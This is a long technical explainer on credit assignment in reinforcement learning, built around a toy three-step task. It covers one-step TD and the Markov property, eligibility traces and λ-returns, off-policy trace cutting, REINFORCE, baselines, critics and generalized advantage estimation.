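The agent can act well without seeing the hidden information, because "always choose PREPARE" is the best policy in both versions and requires no memory. The missing information matters only to the learning rule, which uses the value of the next state as a substitute for everything that happens afterwards. This works if the next state contains everything about the past that affects future rewards, a condition known as the Markov property. Here, the agent can expect a further reward of 5 after PREPARE and 0 after GRAB, but the substitute is 5p in both cases. One-step TD gives the right values for a different task, in which COLLECT gives a reward of 5 with probability p, regardless of the opening move.

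Sutton recognized this weakness in his board-game example. Rating the new position by the bad one is a mistake if the bad position usually loses but always wins when reached from the new one. He called this an "odd case" and expected the sequence of states to help more often than it misleads. But hidden information is common outside board games. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan noted that reinforcement learning theory was confined to Markov tasks, even though many real decisions involve an incompletely known state. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Q-learning often performs poorly when the state is only partly known, because it relies on a strong Markov assumption.

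Learning from complete returns, as profit sharing does, avoids the problem because it doesn't use the shared value of WAIT. TD(λ) methods fall between the two extremes and mix one-step targets with longer stretches of actual reward.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, 2024) uses the disagreement between such methods as a test for hidden state. Two TD estimates with different settings of λ are equal in every Markov task and almost always differ in a broad class of partially observable ones. In the hidden three-step task, one-step TD and complete returns give different values for both opening actions. If the agent picks each opening action half the time, both methods still value the starting state at 3, because the excess credit for GRAB cancels the missing credit for PREPARE. Comparing state values alone would therefore miss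 the hidden state in this task.

The other remedy is to give the agent a better state. For partially observable tasks, Pignatelli and colleagues define policies over histories, which include past observations, actions and rewards. In the three-step task, one bit recording the opening move is enough. WAIT after PREPARE and WAIT after GRAB then have separate values, and the hidden version becomes the visible one. Allen found that training an agent to reduce the discrepancy can help it learn what to remember.

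### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Sutton proved that one-step TD predictions converge, in expected value, to the correct ones. The proof applies to Markov processes that are certain to end, when the learning rate is small enough and the estimates are weighted sums of observed features. The feature vectors of the different states must also be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. The result covers prediction with the agent's behaviour held fixed, and individual estimates can keep fluctuating around the correct values.

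Sutton also proved that if the learner goes through the same finite set of episodes repeatedly, one-step TD settles on the values that would be correct for the Markov process most likely to have produced those episodes. Learning from outcomes instead settles on the values that best fit the outcomes in the set. He used this result to help explain why TD methods had predicted better in his random-walk experiment. It gives no reason to expect TD to predict better in the hidden three-step task, where the observed states don't form a Markov process.

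Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that, for an agent that also chooses its actions, Q-learning converges to the optimal action values with probability 1. The theorem requires a finite Markov task with bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each action in each state, and infinitely many trials of every entry. The learning rates for each entry must sum to infinity so that learning never stalls, and their squares must have a finite sum so that random fluctuations die out. A rate of 1/n on the nth trial meets both conditions. A constant rate of 0.5 doesn't meet the second, but this does no harm in the visible three-step task because nothing there is random once the agent has chosen. Watkins and Dayan extended the result to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end, so it applies to the three-step task with γ = 1.

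*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) credits Tsitsiklis with a 1994 proof that allows a far more general pattern of updates, and Even-Dar and colleagues with more precise convergence rates in 2003. Sarsa also converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state while its random exploration gradually fades to zero. None of these guarantees applies to an agent that stops trying PREPARE after a few episodes.

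Large tasks have too many states for a table, so agents use function approximation, in which a formula or neural network computes the values using adjustable weights that many states share. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly in this case. One danger is that a network may compute the same features for the prepared and unprepared states. It must then give them the same value, so the agent learns as if the task were the hidden one. Sutton's condition of linear independence rules this out, since two states with identical features can't be independent.

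Shared weights can also make the estimates grow without limit when the data come from a different policy. Suppose two states share a single weight w, and their estimated values are w and 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, a step from the first state to the second has a TD error of 2w − w = w, and the update raises the weight by 10%. This raises the second estimate by twice as much as the first, so the gap between them grows.

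On-policy data limit the weight's growth because an agent that enters the second state must also leave it. If leaving ends the episode, that update has a TD error of −2w and cuts the weight by 40%, so the weight shrinks by about a third over the whole episode. Off-policy data may contain many examples of the first step and hardly any of the second, for instance if the agent that recorded them usually did something else in the second state. After 50 updates on the first step alone, the weight is more than 100 times its starting value. A table avoids this runaway growth because each state has its own entry, so raising one estimate leaves the others unchanged.

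## What do eligibility traces add?

In one-step TD learning, each TD error changes only the estimate for the state or action just before it. With an eligibility trace, the same error also changes the estimates for earlier steps. The trace is a number for each state or action that rises when the agent visits that state or takes that action, and then fades. A reward can therefore raise the value of an action taken many steps earlier, within the same episode and without a stored record of that episode.

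### The trace and the TD(λ) rule

Every trace starts the episode at 0. At each step, the learning rule multiplies all the traces by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the action just taken. It then changes every value in proportion to its trace:

e(s, a) ← γλe(s, a), plus 1 if the agent has just taken action a in state s

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδₜe(s, a)

The trace-decay parameter λ is a number from 0 to 1. The method is called TD(λ) when it learns state values and Sarsa(λ) when it learns action values as above.

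This example uses the visible three-step task with λ = 0.9, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and all values starting at 0. In the first episode, the agent prepares. The TD errors at PREPARE and WAIT are 0, because the agent has received no reward yet and all values are still 0. The error at COLLECT is 5, and the rule applies it to all three actions.

| | PREPARE | WAIT | COLLECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace when the 5 arrives | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
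| Value after one episode, with traces | 2.025 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Value after one episode, one-step TD | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

With eligibility traces, a single episode in which the agent chooses PREPARE raises that action's estimated value above GRAB's, which can't exceed 1. One-step TD needed four such episodes. An agent that explores 10% of the time now needs about 20 episodes on average to change its preference, instead of 80.

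### The λ-return

The trace works backwards from each error. The same learning rule can also be described forwards from each action, which makes it easier to see what the values are moving towards.

An n-step return uses n actual rewards and then the current estimate for whatever remains:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1 this is the one-step TD target. The λ-return, written Lₜ here, is a weighted average of the n-step returns for every n, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ each time:

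Lₜ = (1 − λ)(Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …)

Once n steps reach the end of the episode, the n-step return is the complete return, which gets all the remaining weight. For PREPARE with λ = 0.9, the one-step return has a weight of 0.1, the two-step return 0.09 and the complete return 0.81. In the first episode these returns are 0, 0 and 5, so the λ-return is 4.05. Moving PREPARE's value halfway to 4.05 gives 2.025, the same value the trace produced.

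To see why the two calculations agree, write the λ-return recursively, as Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do:

Lₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λLₜ₊₁]

Subtracting V(sₜ) from both sides leaves the TD error δₜ plus γλ times the same expression one step later. Repeating this to the end of the episode gives

Lₜ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

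The forward view updates each state by adding up all the later TD errors, while the backward view shares each TD error among all the earlier states. Both give an error k steps after a state the weight (γλ)ᵏ in that state's update, so the totals match.

The match is exact only if the estimates used in the TD errors don't change during the episode. The three-step task meets this condition even with an update at every step, because no state repeats and each has its own table entry. In a task with repeated states or shared weights, the two views differ slightly. Elelimy and White note that the variant true online TD(λ) removes the condition, but researchers have not yet extended it to neural networks.

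At λ = 0, every trace vanishes after one step and the method is one-step TD. At λ = 1, traces fade only through discounting, and the target is the complete return. Sutton proved that when predictions are weighted sums of features, TD(1) makes the same total change per episode as waiting for the outcome and then correcting every prediction towards it. TD(1) can need far less memory because it keeps a running sum instead of storing the episode.

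### The hidden task: a cure for lasting myopia

In the hidden version, one-step TD never learns to prefer PREPARE, because GRAB also gets bootstrapped credit for the reward of 5. An eligibility trace can remove that undeserved credit. Suppose the agent has prepared once, with the settings used above, so that WAIT has a value of 2.25 and COLLECT has a value of 2.5. When the agent then tries GRAB for the first time, the first TD error is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, which raises GRAB to 1.625. A small error at WAIT raises it to 1.74. COLLECT then gives no reward, so the TD error is −2.5. GRAB still has a trace of 0.81, so its value falls to 0.725. One-step TD would have applied that last error only to COLLECT and left GRAB at 1.625.

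The λ-return shows where this leads in the long run. For either opening action, the target contains the same estimates for WAIT and COLLECT, with the same weights. The differences are GRAB's reward of 1, and the actual reward of 5 that follows PREPARE, which has a weight of (γλ)². PREPARE's lead over GRAB is therefore

5(γλ)² − 1

This is positive only when γλ is greater than √0.2, or about 0.447. The table gives the values the method approaches when γ = 1 and the agent picks each opening action half the time.

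| λ | PREPARE | GRAB | PREPARE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.125 | 2.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 4.525 | 1.475 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The lead doesn't depend on how often the agent prepares, so the agent still learns the wrong preference at a setting of 0.4 if it explores more, and still learns the right one at 0.5 if it rarely prepares. Here traces change which action the agent ends up preferring as well as how fast it learns, although the objective is the same throughout.

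Eligibility traces solve this problem only when the delay is short enough. If the 5 in the hidden task arrives n steps after the opening move, the lead becomes 5(γλ)ⁿ − 1. With γ = 1, the lead stays positive for delays of up to 15 steps when λ = 0.9 and up to 160 steps when λ = 0.99. When the states in between carry no information about the opening move, λ discounts the delayed reward just as γ would, even if the designer set γ to 1.

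### Sutton's random-walk experiment

A high λ can cure myopia, but setting λ to 1 and learning from complete returns can make predictions less accurate, as Sutton's experiment shows in a task without hidden state. Seven states, A to G, are in a row. Each walk starts at D in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. The outcome is 0 at A and 1 at G, and the learner must predict it from each of the five inner states. The correct predictions for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

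Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and tried seven values of λ from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, he presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled. The average error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1, a difference well beyond the standard error of about 0.01. Setting λ = 1 gives the closest possible fit to the outcomes in the training set, but the outcomes of only ten walks depend heavily on chance, so the closest fit to them doesn't best predict the next walk.

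In the second experiment, the learner saw each training set only once, starting with every prediction at 0.5. Sutton also varied the learning rate. Again λ = 1 did worst at every learning rate, but the best value was now about 0.3. One-step TD (λ = 0) did less well because it passes credit back slowly. After the walk D, E, F, G, it changes only the prediction for F. With λ = 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction for F rises by 0.1, E by 0.03 and D by 0.009. This faster spread of credit didn't matter when the learner could repeat the same walks as often as it needed. The best λ therefore depends on how much experience the agent has, as well as on the task.

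### Bias against variance

Lowering λ makes a λ-return rely more on estimates, which may be wrong, and less on actual rewards, which vary by chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) expect intermediate values of λ to balance solution quality, learning speed and variance.

Suppose COLLECT pays 10 or 0 after PREPARE, with equal probability, so the average is still 5. Early in training, the estimates for WAIT and COLLECT are both 0. With γ = 1, the target for PREPARE then behaves as follows.

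| λ | Average target | Shortfall from 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 4.05 | 0.95 | 4.05 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the visible version, the shortfall disappears as the estimates for WAIT and COLLECT improve, so λ affects only how the estimates reach the correct values. In the hidden version, part of the shortfall is permanent, because no single estimate for WAIT can be right after both opening moves. The same thing happens in a neural network that can't represent the true values. Elelimy and colleagues point out that the choice of λ then changes the solution.

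### The assumption that recent actions matter more

A fading trace always gives more credit to recent actions. This is harmless in the three-step task, where only the first action is a choice. In a task with choices at every step, an irrelevant late action can get more credit than the early action that caused the reward, and the learner needs many episodes to average this out.

*Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) finds that TD learning doesn't easily allow a rule to give an earlier action more weight than a later one, even when the earlier action is the one that matters. Suppose the target for an action gives its successive TD errors the weights w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, apart from discounting. Rearranging the target into n-step returns gives the n-step return a weight of wₙ₋₁ − wₙ. For a normal trace, wₙ is λⁿ, so this weight is the usual (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹.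 But if the weight rises from one TD error to the next, one of the n-step returns gets a negative weight, and the update pushes the value away from that return.

These negative weights weaken the guarantee that each round of updates shrinks the error, and the paper gives a counterexample in which learning diverges. The condition it identifies is that the weights never increase with time. They can stay equal, as in complete returns, so the agent doesn't have to favour recent actions. But the condition rules out skipping irrelevant steps and then crediting an old action for a later TD error, which the umbrella problem seems to require. The paper concludes that methods that do this would probably need a different kind of learning signal.

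### Repeated actions and replacing traces

The trace described so far is called an accumulating trace because each repeat of an action adds another 1. This can give the most credit to the least useful action. Suppose the first state of the three-step task also offers LOITER, which gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. In its first episode, the agent loiters five times, then prepares and eventually collects a reward of 5. With λ = 0.9, LOITER's five visits give it a combined trace of 2.99 when the reward arrives, compared with 0.81 for PREPARE. At a learning rate of 0.5, LOITER's value rises to 7.46, which is more than the total reward possible in any episode, while PREPARE's rises to 2.025.

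A replacing trace resets to 1 at each repeat instead of increasing by 1. With this change, LOITER's trace is 0.73 when the reward arrives, so its value rises only to 1.82, below PREPARE's. Singh and Sutton (1996) introduced the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces*. They showed that, at λ = 1 without discounting, accumulating traces correspond to averaging the returns after every visit to a state, which gives a biased estimate from limited data, while replacing traces correspond to averaging only the returns after the first visit in each episode, which is unbiased. In their experiments, the agent also learned better with replacing traces on the mountain-car task, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

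The idea doesn't apply directly to neural networks, where each weight has its own trace and most weights are active at every step. *Adaptive and Multiple Time-scale Eligibility Traces for Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends replacing traces to networks but notes that the extended traces no longer match the λ-return.

### Why off-policy learning cuts the trace

One-step Q-learning can learn the value of the best choices from the experience of an agent that explores, because its target goes no further than the next state. An n-step return may include the consequences of a later exploratory action, in which case it doesn't measure the value of the best choices.

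The longer version of the three-step task has 32 further choices after PREPARE. In that version, complete returns from an exploring agent would lower the estimated value of PREPARE to 0.97, the same as Sarsa's, although the correct value for Q-learning is 5.

Watkins's Q(λ) deals with this by resetting all traces to zero whenever the agent takes an action that doesn't have the highest estimated value. The return for PREPARE then stops just before the wrong turn and uses the best estimated value at that point. The exploratory action starts a new trace, so an agent that tries PREPARE while it still prefers GRAB can credit PREPARE with everything that follows. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes the same reset in current deep Q-learning, along with the usual reset between episodes.

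The drawback is that frequent exploration keeps traces short. In the 32-step example, credit can pass from the reward to PREPARE in one go only if the agent takes no exploratory action between the two.

A gentler method is importance sampling, which multiplies the trace at each step by the probability of the action under the policy being learned, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. This corrects the average, but the product can become very large. If the policy being learned always takes one action and the data come from a coin toss between two, each ratio is 2 or 0. After ten steps, the product is 1,024 in one case out of 1,024 and zero otherwise. Elelimy and colleagues warn that this variance degrades performance in practice.

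*Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Munos, Stepleton and colleagues, 2016) introduced Retrace, which caps each ratio at 1 before multiplying it by λ, so the trace can shrink but never grow. If the policy being learned always takes the highest-valued action, the capped ratio is 1 for that action and 0 for any other, which is Watkins's rule. If the policy gives other actions some probability, an unlikely action weakens the trace without reducing it to zero.

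### Traces in deep networks

In a neural network, each weight has its own trace. At each step, the gradient is added to the trace, measuring how strongly the weight affected the current value estimate. In *Investigating Recurrence and Eligibility Traces in Deep Q-Networks*, Harb and Precup (2017) found that traces helped in some Atari games and that results depended heavily on the optimizer, the method that turns gradients into weight changes.

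Traces still remained rare in deep reinforcement learning. Most deep Q-learning systems store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, which breaks up the order of events that a trace depends on. Streaming methods, which learn from each step as it arrives and then discard it, were known to be unstable with deep networks. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested several standard algorithms in streaming form on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. The algorithms typically performed close to random play, even with the best of 30 settings chosen for each task.

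Stream-X combines eligibility traces with normalized inputs and rewards, measures to stabilize the network, and a limit on the size of each weight change. With a single configuration for each algorithm, it often performed about as well as methods that store past experience. One version learned Pong from the screen image on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, raising its win rate from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps.

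The traces' contribution to this success varies by game. When Elsayed and colleagues removed only the traces, performance collapsed in Frostbite, but the final result in Enduro was about the same. The effects of the method's other components varied similarly, so traces are useful but don't fix unstable learning on their own.

The runaway growth described for one-step TD with shared weights can also occur with traces. Gradient TD methods counter it by accounting for how a weight change alters the target as well as the estimate. Elelimy and colleagues combined this correction with traces, using a second network to predict the TD error. Their streaming method, QRC(λ), beat Watkins's Q(λ) and the earlier Stream-Q in all five games of MinAtar, a simplified set of Atari games. They also added the correction to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that learns from λ-returns over short stored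 runs. The new version clearly beat PPO on two simulated robots and performed about the same on two others. No one has yet proved that the corrected update converges with neural networks.

Elelimy and White identified another problem, which arises when the optimizer changes the step size during training. In the forward view, the correction to an action uses the step size from when that action was taken. Multiplying the finished trace by the latest step size gives a different result. If the step size in the three-step task is 0.5 at PREPARE and has fallen to 0.1 by COLLECT, the first episode should raise PREPARE by 2.025, but using the latest step size raises it by only 0.405. The step size must therefore go into the trace together with the gradient.

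Adam, the most common optimizer, can't do this exactly because its step size in the forward view depends on the λ-return, which the agent doesn't yet know. Elelimy and White designed an alternative that uses only the gradients of the network's outputs. With it, their streaming methods beat Stream-Q in all five MinAtar games. They also matched or beat PPO on most of seven simulated robot tasks, although PPO did better on a walking robot. Adam with the careless trace didn't learn to control the simulated humanoid at all. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead chooses each step size to produce a specified change in the network's output, and reports results often comparable to those of methods that store experience.

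These good scores on standard benchmarks are weak evidence of how well traces handle long delays. Elelimy and White used λ = 0.8 for the robot tasks. With that setting, a trace falls to about 1% of its initial value after 20 steps, even without discounting. In the stretched hidden task, PREPARE would beat GRAB only over delays of at most seven steps with the same λ.

A network with memory can avoid this limit by recording the opening move. To learn what to record, it needs a learning rule that accounts for how earlier observations shaped the current memory. The method in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) carries this information forward at every step and combines it with eligibility traces. It assigned credit over longer delays than streaming versions that account for only one step of the memory's history, and it was competitive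 with PPO on five memory tasks.

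## Which actions and which parts of a network does a policy gradient reinforce?

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making each action more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It credits every action with all the reward that follows, however late, so its average update isn't myopic. But individual updates are noisy, and the usual ways of reducing the noise reintroduce value estimates and some of their errors.

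### Deriving REINFORCE

The policy is now a neural network with weights θ, and training should change θ to increase the expected return. ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. This derivation assumes γ = 1.

Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, starts from a single reward. The reward at step t depends only on what happened up to step t. The probability of that stretch of the episode, P, is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because the weights don't affect them. Since ∇P = P∇log P, the gradient of the expected reward is

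∇E[rₜ] = E[rₜ(∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ))]

This pairs every action up to step t with the whole of rₜ, without any fading for distance. Adding up the rewards and then collecting the terms for each action gives

∇E[G₁] = E[G₁∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + G₂∇log π(a₂ | s₂) + …]

Researchers call the return Gₜ the reward-to-go in this setting. REINFORCE runs an episode and uses the sum inside the brackets as its estimate of the gradient. For every step t, it makes the update

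θ ← θ + αGₜ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

If the agent prepares in the three-step task, then PREPARE, WAIT and COLLECT each get a credit of 5. If it grabs, GRAB gets 1 and the later actions get 0. REINFORCE never uses the value of the next state, so the credits are the same in the hidden version, where one-step TD failed.

Suppose a single weight θ sets the opening choice, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) as the probability of PREPARE. At θ = 0, the agent prepares half the time, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 0.5 for PREPARE and −0.5 for GRAB. With α = 1, an episode with PREPARE therefore changes θ by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and one with GRAB changes it by 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The average change is 1, which is the correct gradient because the expected return is 1 + 4p and p rises with θ at a rate of 0.25, giving 4 × 0.25 = 1.

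### Why undeserved credit averages out

COLLECT's credit of 5 has no effect in the original task, because an action that already has a probability of 1 can't become more likely. Suppose the agent can collect with its left or right hand, both work equally well, and it uses each half the time. After PREPARE, whichever hand it uses gets a credit of 5. Using the left hand moves the weight for the choice of hand by 2.5 towards the left, and using the right hand moves it by 2.5 towards the right, so the average change is zero.

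This holds in general because the probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, whatever the weights:

E[∇log π(a | s)] = Σ π(a | s)∇log π(a | s) = ∇Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

Multiplying by any number that doesn't depend on the action still gives zero. Here the number is 5, whichever hand the agent uses.

The same identity applies to past rewards. Textbooks often multiply every action's gradient by the whole return, then switch to the reward-to-go because an action can't affect earlier rewards. After GRAB, using the whole return would give the choice of hand a credit of 1 for a reward that arrived two steps earlier. Siboni shows that such terms average to zero, so the switch removes a source of noise without changing the expected update.

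Noise from later rewards remains. In a single episode, the meaningless update to the choice of hand is as large as the biggest update to the opening choice. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) points out that this noise grows with the length of the task, because the effect of one action is mixed with the effects of all the others. Suppose 100 more steps follow the three-step task, each giving +1 or −1 at random whatever the agent does. Their total has a standard deviation of 10, and REINFORCE credits all of it to the opening move. The update to θ still averages 1, but its standard deviation is now about 5. Averaged over 100 episodes, the update is still only about two standard errors from zero.

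Noise can also make an agent short-sighted. The averages above assume a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. An agent that prepares in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of not preparing at all in 20 attempts. During such a run, every update makes GRAB more likely and PREPARE less likely, because GRAB earns a credit of 1 and REINFORCE subtracts no baseline from it. With a large learning rate, a few such runs can leave the agent grabbing almost every time, even though the expected update always favours PREPARE.

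### Baselines and critics

A baseline is a number that the learning rule subtracts from the credit before each update. It can depend on the state and on anything that happened earlier, but not on the action, so by the identity above, subtracting it doesn't change the average update. The natural baseline for the half-and-half agent is the value of the starting state, which is 3.

| Opening action | Credit without baseline | Change in θ | Credit with baseline | Change in θ |
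|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARE | 5 | +2.5 | +2 | +1 |
| GRAB | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | +1 |
| Average | 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

With the baseline, both outcomes lead to the same correct update, so the noise is gone. For the agent that prepares only 5% of the time, the starting state has a value of 1.2, so GRAB's credit is −0.2. Even a run of episodes without PREPARE therefore moves the policy towards PREPARE. But this requires an accurate baseline. If the agent estimated the baseline from that same run, it would get 1, and GRAB's credit would be 0.

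Using the state value as the baseline makes the average credit for an action equal to its advantage. According to Schulman and colleagues, crediting each action with its exact advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. A baseline alone doesn't reduce the variance that far, because the reward-to-go still includes chance events after the action. In the version with 100 random steps, subtracting 3 doesn't remove the noise from those steps.

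In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second learned function that estimates state values. The simplest version replaces the reward-to-go with the critic's estimate of the next state's value, so the credit for an action is the one-step TD error, δₜ.

In the visible three-step task, an exact critic for the half-and-half agent values the starting state at 3, the states after PREPARE at 5 and those after GRAB at 0. The credits (reward plus next value minus current value) are then:

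- PREPARE: 0 + 5 − 3 = +2
- GRAB: 1 + 0 − 3 = −2
- WAIT after PREPARE: 0 + 5 − 5 = 0
- COLLECT after PREPARE: 5 + 0 − 5 = 0

COLLECT gets no credit, although the agent receives the reward of 5 when it takes that action, because the critic had already predicted the reward. GRAB becomes less likely even though it brings an immediate reward. The random steps add no noise to the credit for the opening move, because the critic's estimate already averages over them.

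An exact critic effectively removes the delay between an action and its reward. Schulman and colleagues connect this with reward shaping, adding artificial rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. Using TD errors as credit is like training the actor on a task in which PREPARE earns a reward of 2 immediately and no further reward follows. With these shaped rewards, even a rule that credits only the component active when the reward arrives would train the actor to prepare.

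But this moves the problem of delayed credit to the critic, which must learn the values first. In the hidden version, where WAIT has a single value of 2.5, PREPARE's credit becomes 0 + 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and GRAB's becomes 1 + 2.5 − 3 = +0.5, so the actor learns to grab. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias worse than variance. More data reduces variance, but a biased method can settle on a poor policy no matter how much data it has.

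### Generalized advantage estimation

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) offers a range of choices between the full reward-to-go and the one-step TD error. It credits each action with a fading sum of TD errors:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The generalized advantage estimator is the λ-return minus the critic's value for the current state. Schulman and colleagues trace the formula to Kimura and Kobayashi (1998), and their own analysis extends it to a wider set of algorithms.

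The next table gives the credits for the half-and-half agent with γ = 1. The WAIT and COLLECT columns are for episodes in which the agent prepared. An untrained critic values every state at 0.

| Task and critic | λ | PREPARE | WAIT | COLLECT | GRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, exact critic | any | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Visible, untrained critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Visible, untrained critic | 0.95 | 4.51 | 4.75 | 5 | 1 |
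| Hidden, best possible critic | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden, best possible critic | 0.95 | 1.76 | 2.38 | 2.5 | −1.76 |

As in TD learning, a low λ makes the actor permanently myopic in the hidden task, but in the visible task the actor is myopic only until the critic improves.

Schulman and colleagues define a response function to show where an action's advantage comes from. For each delay, it gives the expected reward after the action minus the expected reward under the agent's usual behaviour. PREPARE has an immediate response of −0.5, because the agent's usual behaviour would earn GRAB's reward of 1 half the time, and a response of +2.5 two steps later. These sum to its advantage of 2. In the hidden task, GAE gives PREPARE a credit of −0.5 + 2.5λ², so at λ = 0 it counts only the immediate loss.

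In Schulman et al.'s experiments with generalized advantage estimation, the best value of λ was much lower than the best value of γ. They suggest this is because lowering λ adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas lowering γ adds bias even with a perfect critic. They used the method to train simulated two-legged robots to run and to stand up from the ground. The networks had more than 10,000 weights, and training used simulated experience equivalent to one to two weeks of real time.

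### From actions to weights

So far, credit has gone to actions. The factor ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) passes it on to the network's weights, and backpropagation computes this factor. It starts from the log-probability of the chosen action and works back through the layers, finding how much a small change in each weight would have changed that log-probability. *Credit Assignment Techniques* (2019) describes this as a form of credit assignment too, because it answers the question of how individual weights or units affect the objective. It is the structural half of Minsky's problem. The full update adds up both kinds of credit over the episode:

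change in θ = α(Â₁∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + Â₂∇log π(a₂ | s₂) + …)

The advantage estimates how good the action was, and the gradient shows which weights could have made it more likely. A weight that didn't influence the choice gets no credit, even if it was in use at the time.

In an example network with three hidden units, all three have an activation of 1 at step 1. Unit A's connections raise the probability of PREPARE relative to GRAB, unit C's lower it by the same amount, and unit B's make no difference. The effects of A and C cancel, so the agent chooses PREPARE half the time. The table shows how the update pushes each unit's activation when the credit is the exact advantage.

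| Unit | Connection to PREPARE minus connection to GRAB | Push after PREPARE (advantage +2) | Push after GRAB (advantage −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The update weakens Unit C, even though C was active just before the agent prepared and earned 5, because C made preparing less likely. The update strengthens Unit A even after an episode in which the agent grabbed. Being active before a reward is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a unit to be strengthened.

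A computation that played no part in a decision can still gain influence over later ones, as unit B does. The weights feeding into unit B stay the same, because changing its activation wouldn't have changed the choice. But the update strengthens its connection to PREPARE and weakens its connection to GRAB, so unit B makes PREPARE more likely in the next episode.

### Weights that serve several steps

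When a network uses the same weights at every step, a policy gradient method computes a gradient for each step from that step's activations, then sums the gradients. With an exact critic in the visible task, COLLECT contributes nothing to the sum, so the whole update comes from the opening choice.

Sharing weights across steps has side effects, though. Suppose the weight θ that makes PREPARE more likely at step 1 also makes the agent more likely to collect with its left hand at step 3. With an exact critic, every episode raises θ because of the choice at step 1, so the agent learns both to prepare and to use its left hand, even though the left hand never produced more reward than the right. More episodes won't average this out, because each step already gets the correct credit. The training signal doesn't counteract the habit unless the right hand later turns out to produce more reward. In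 that case, the right hand's advantage would weaken the habit, and a larger network could use other weights to separate the two choices.

### Credit for remembering

A recurrent network carries a memory from step to step as a set of activations that it updates at each step. Suppose the colour of a light at step 1 shows which of two boxes contains the reward of 5, and the agent opens a box at step 3. The reward immediately follows the choice of box, so even a learning rule with γ = 0 would credit the right action. But the agent can choose well only if it stored the colour of the light two steps earlier.

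Backpropagation through time trains it to do this by treating the steps of the episode as layers of one deep network. The gradient passes from the choice of box back through the memory to the weights as they acted at step 1. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) expresses the general calculation as a recursion. The sensitivity of the return to the state at one step is that state's immediate effect on the reward, plus the sensitivity at the next step carried back through the transition between them.

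Backpropagating through a long episode takes a lot of computation, so programmers often truncate it. The network keeps its memory across the cut-off, but the gradient stops there. For example, an agent might see a colour at step 1 and need to remember it to choose the right box at step 3. If the gradient covers only steps 2 and 3, the choice of box can train the agent to use its memory better, but not to store the colour at step 1. The agent may still store the colour by luck, or because it uses the same weights at every step and those weights learned to store things at later steps.

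PREPARE still gets credit under truncation, because its gradient begins at step 1 and its advantage still includes the reward of 5. Truncation directly makes the agent forgetful rather than short-sighted, but forgetfulness can lead to short-sightedness through the critic. In the hidden task, the actor learns to grab if the critic has forgotten the opening move and λ is low.

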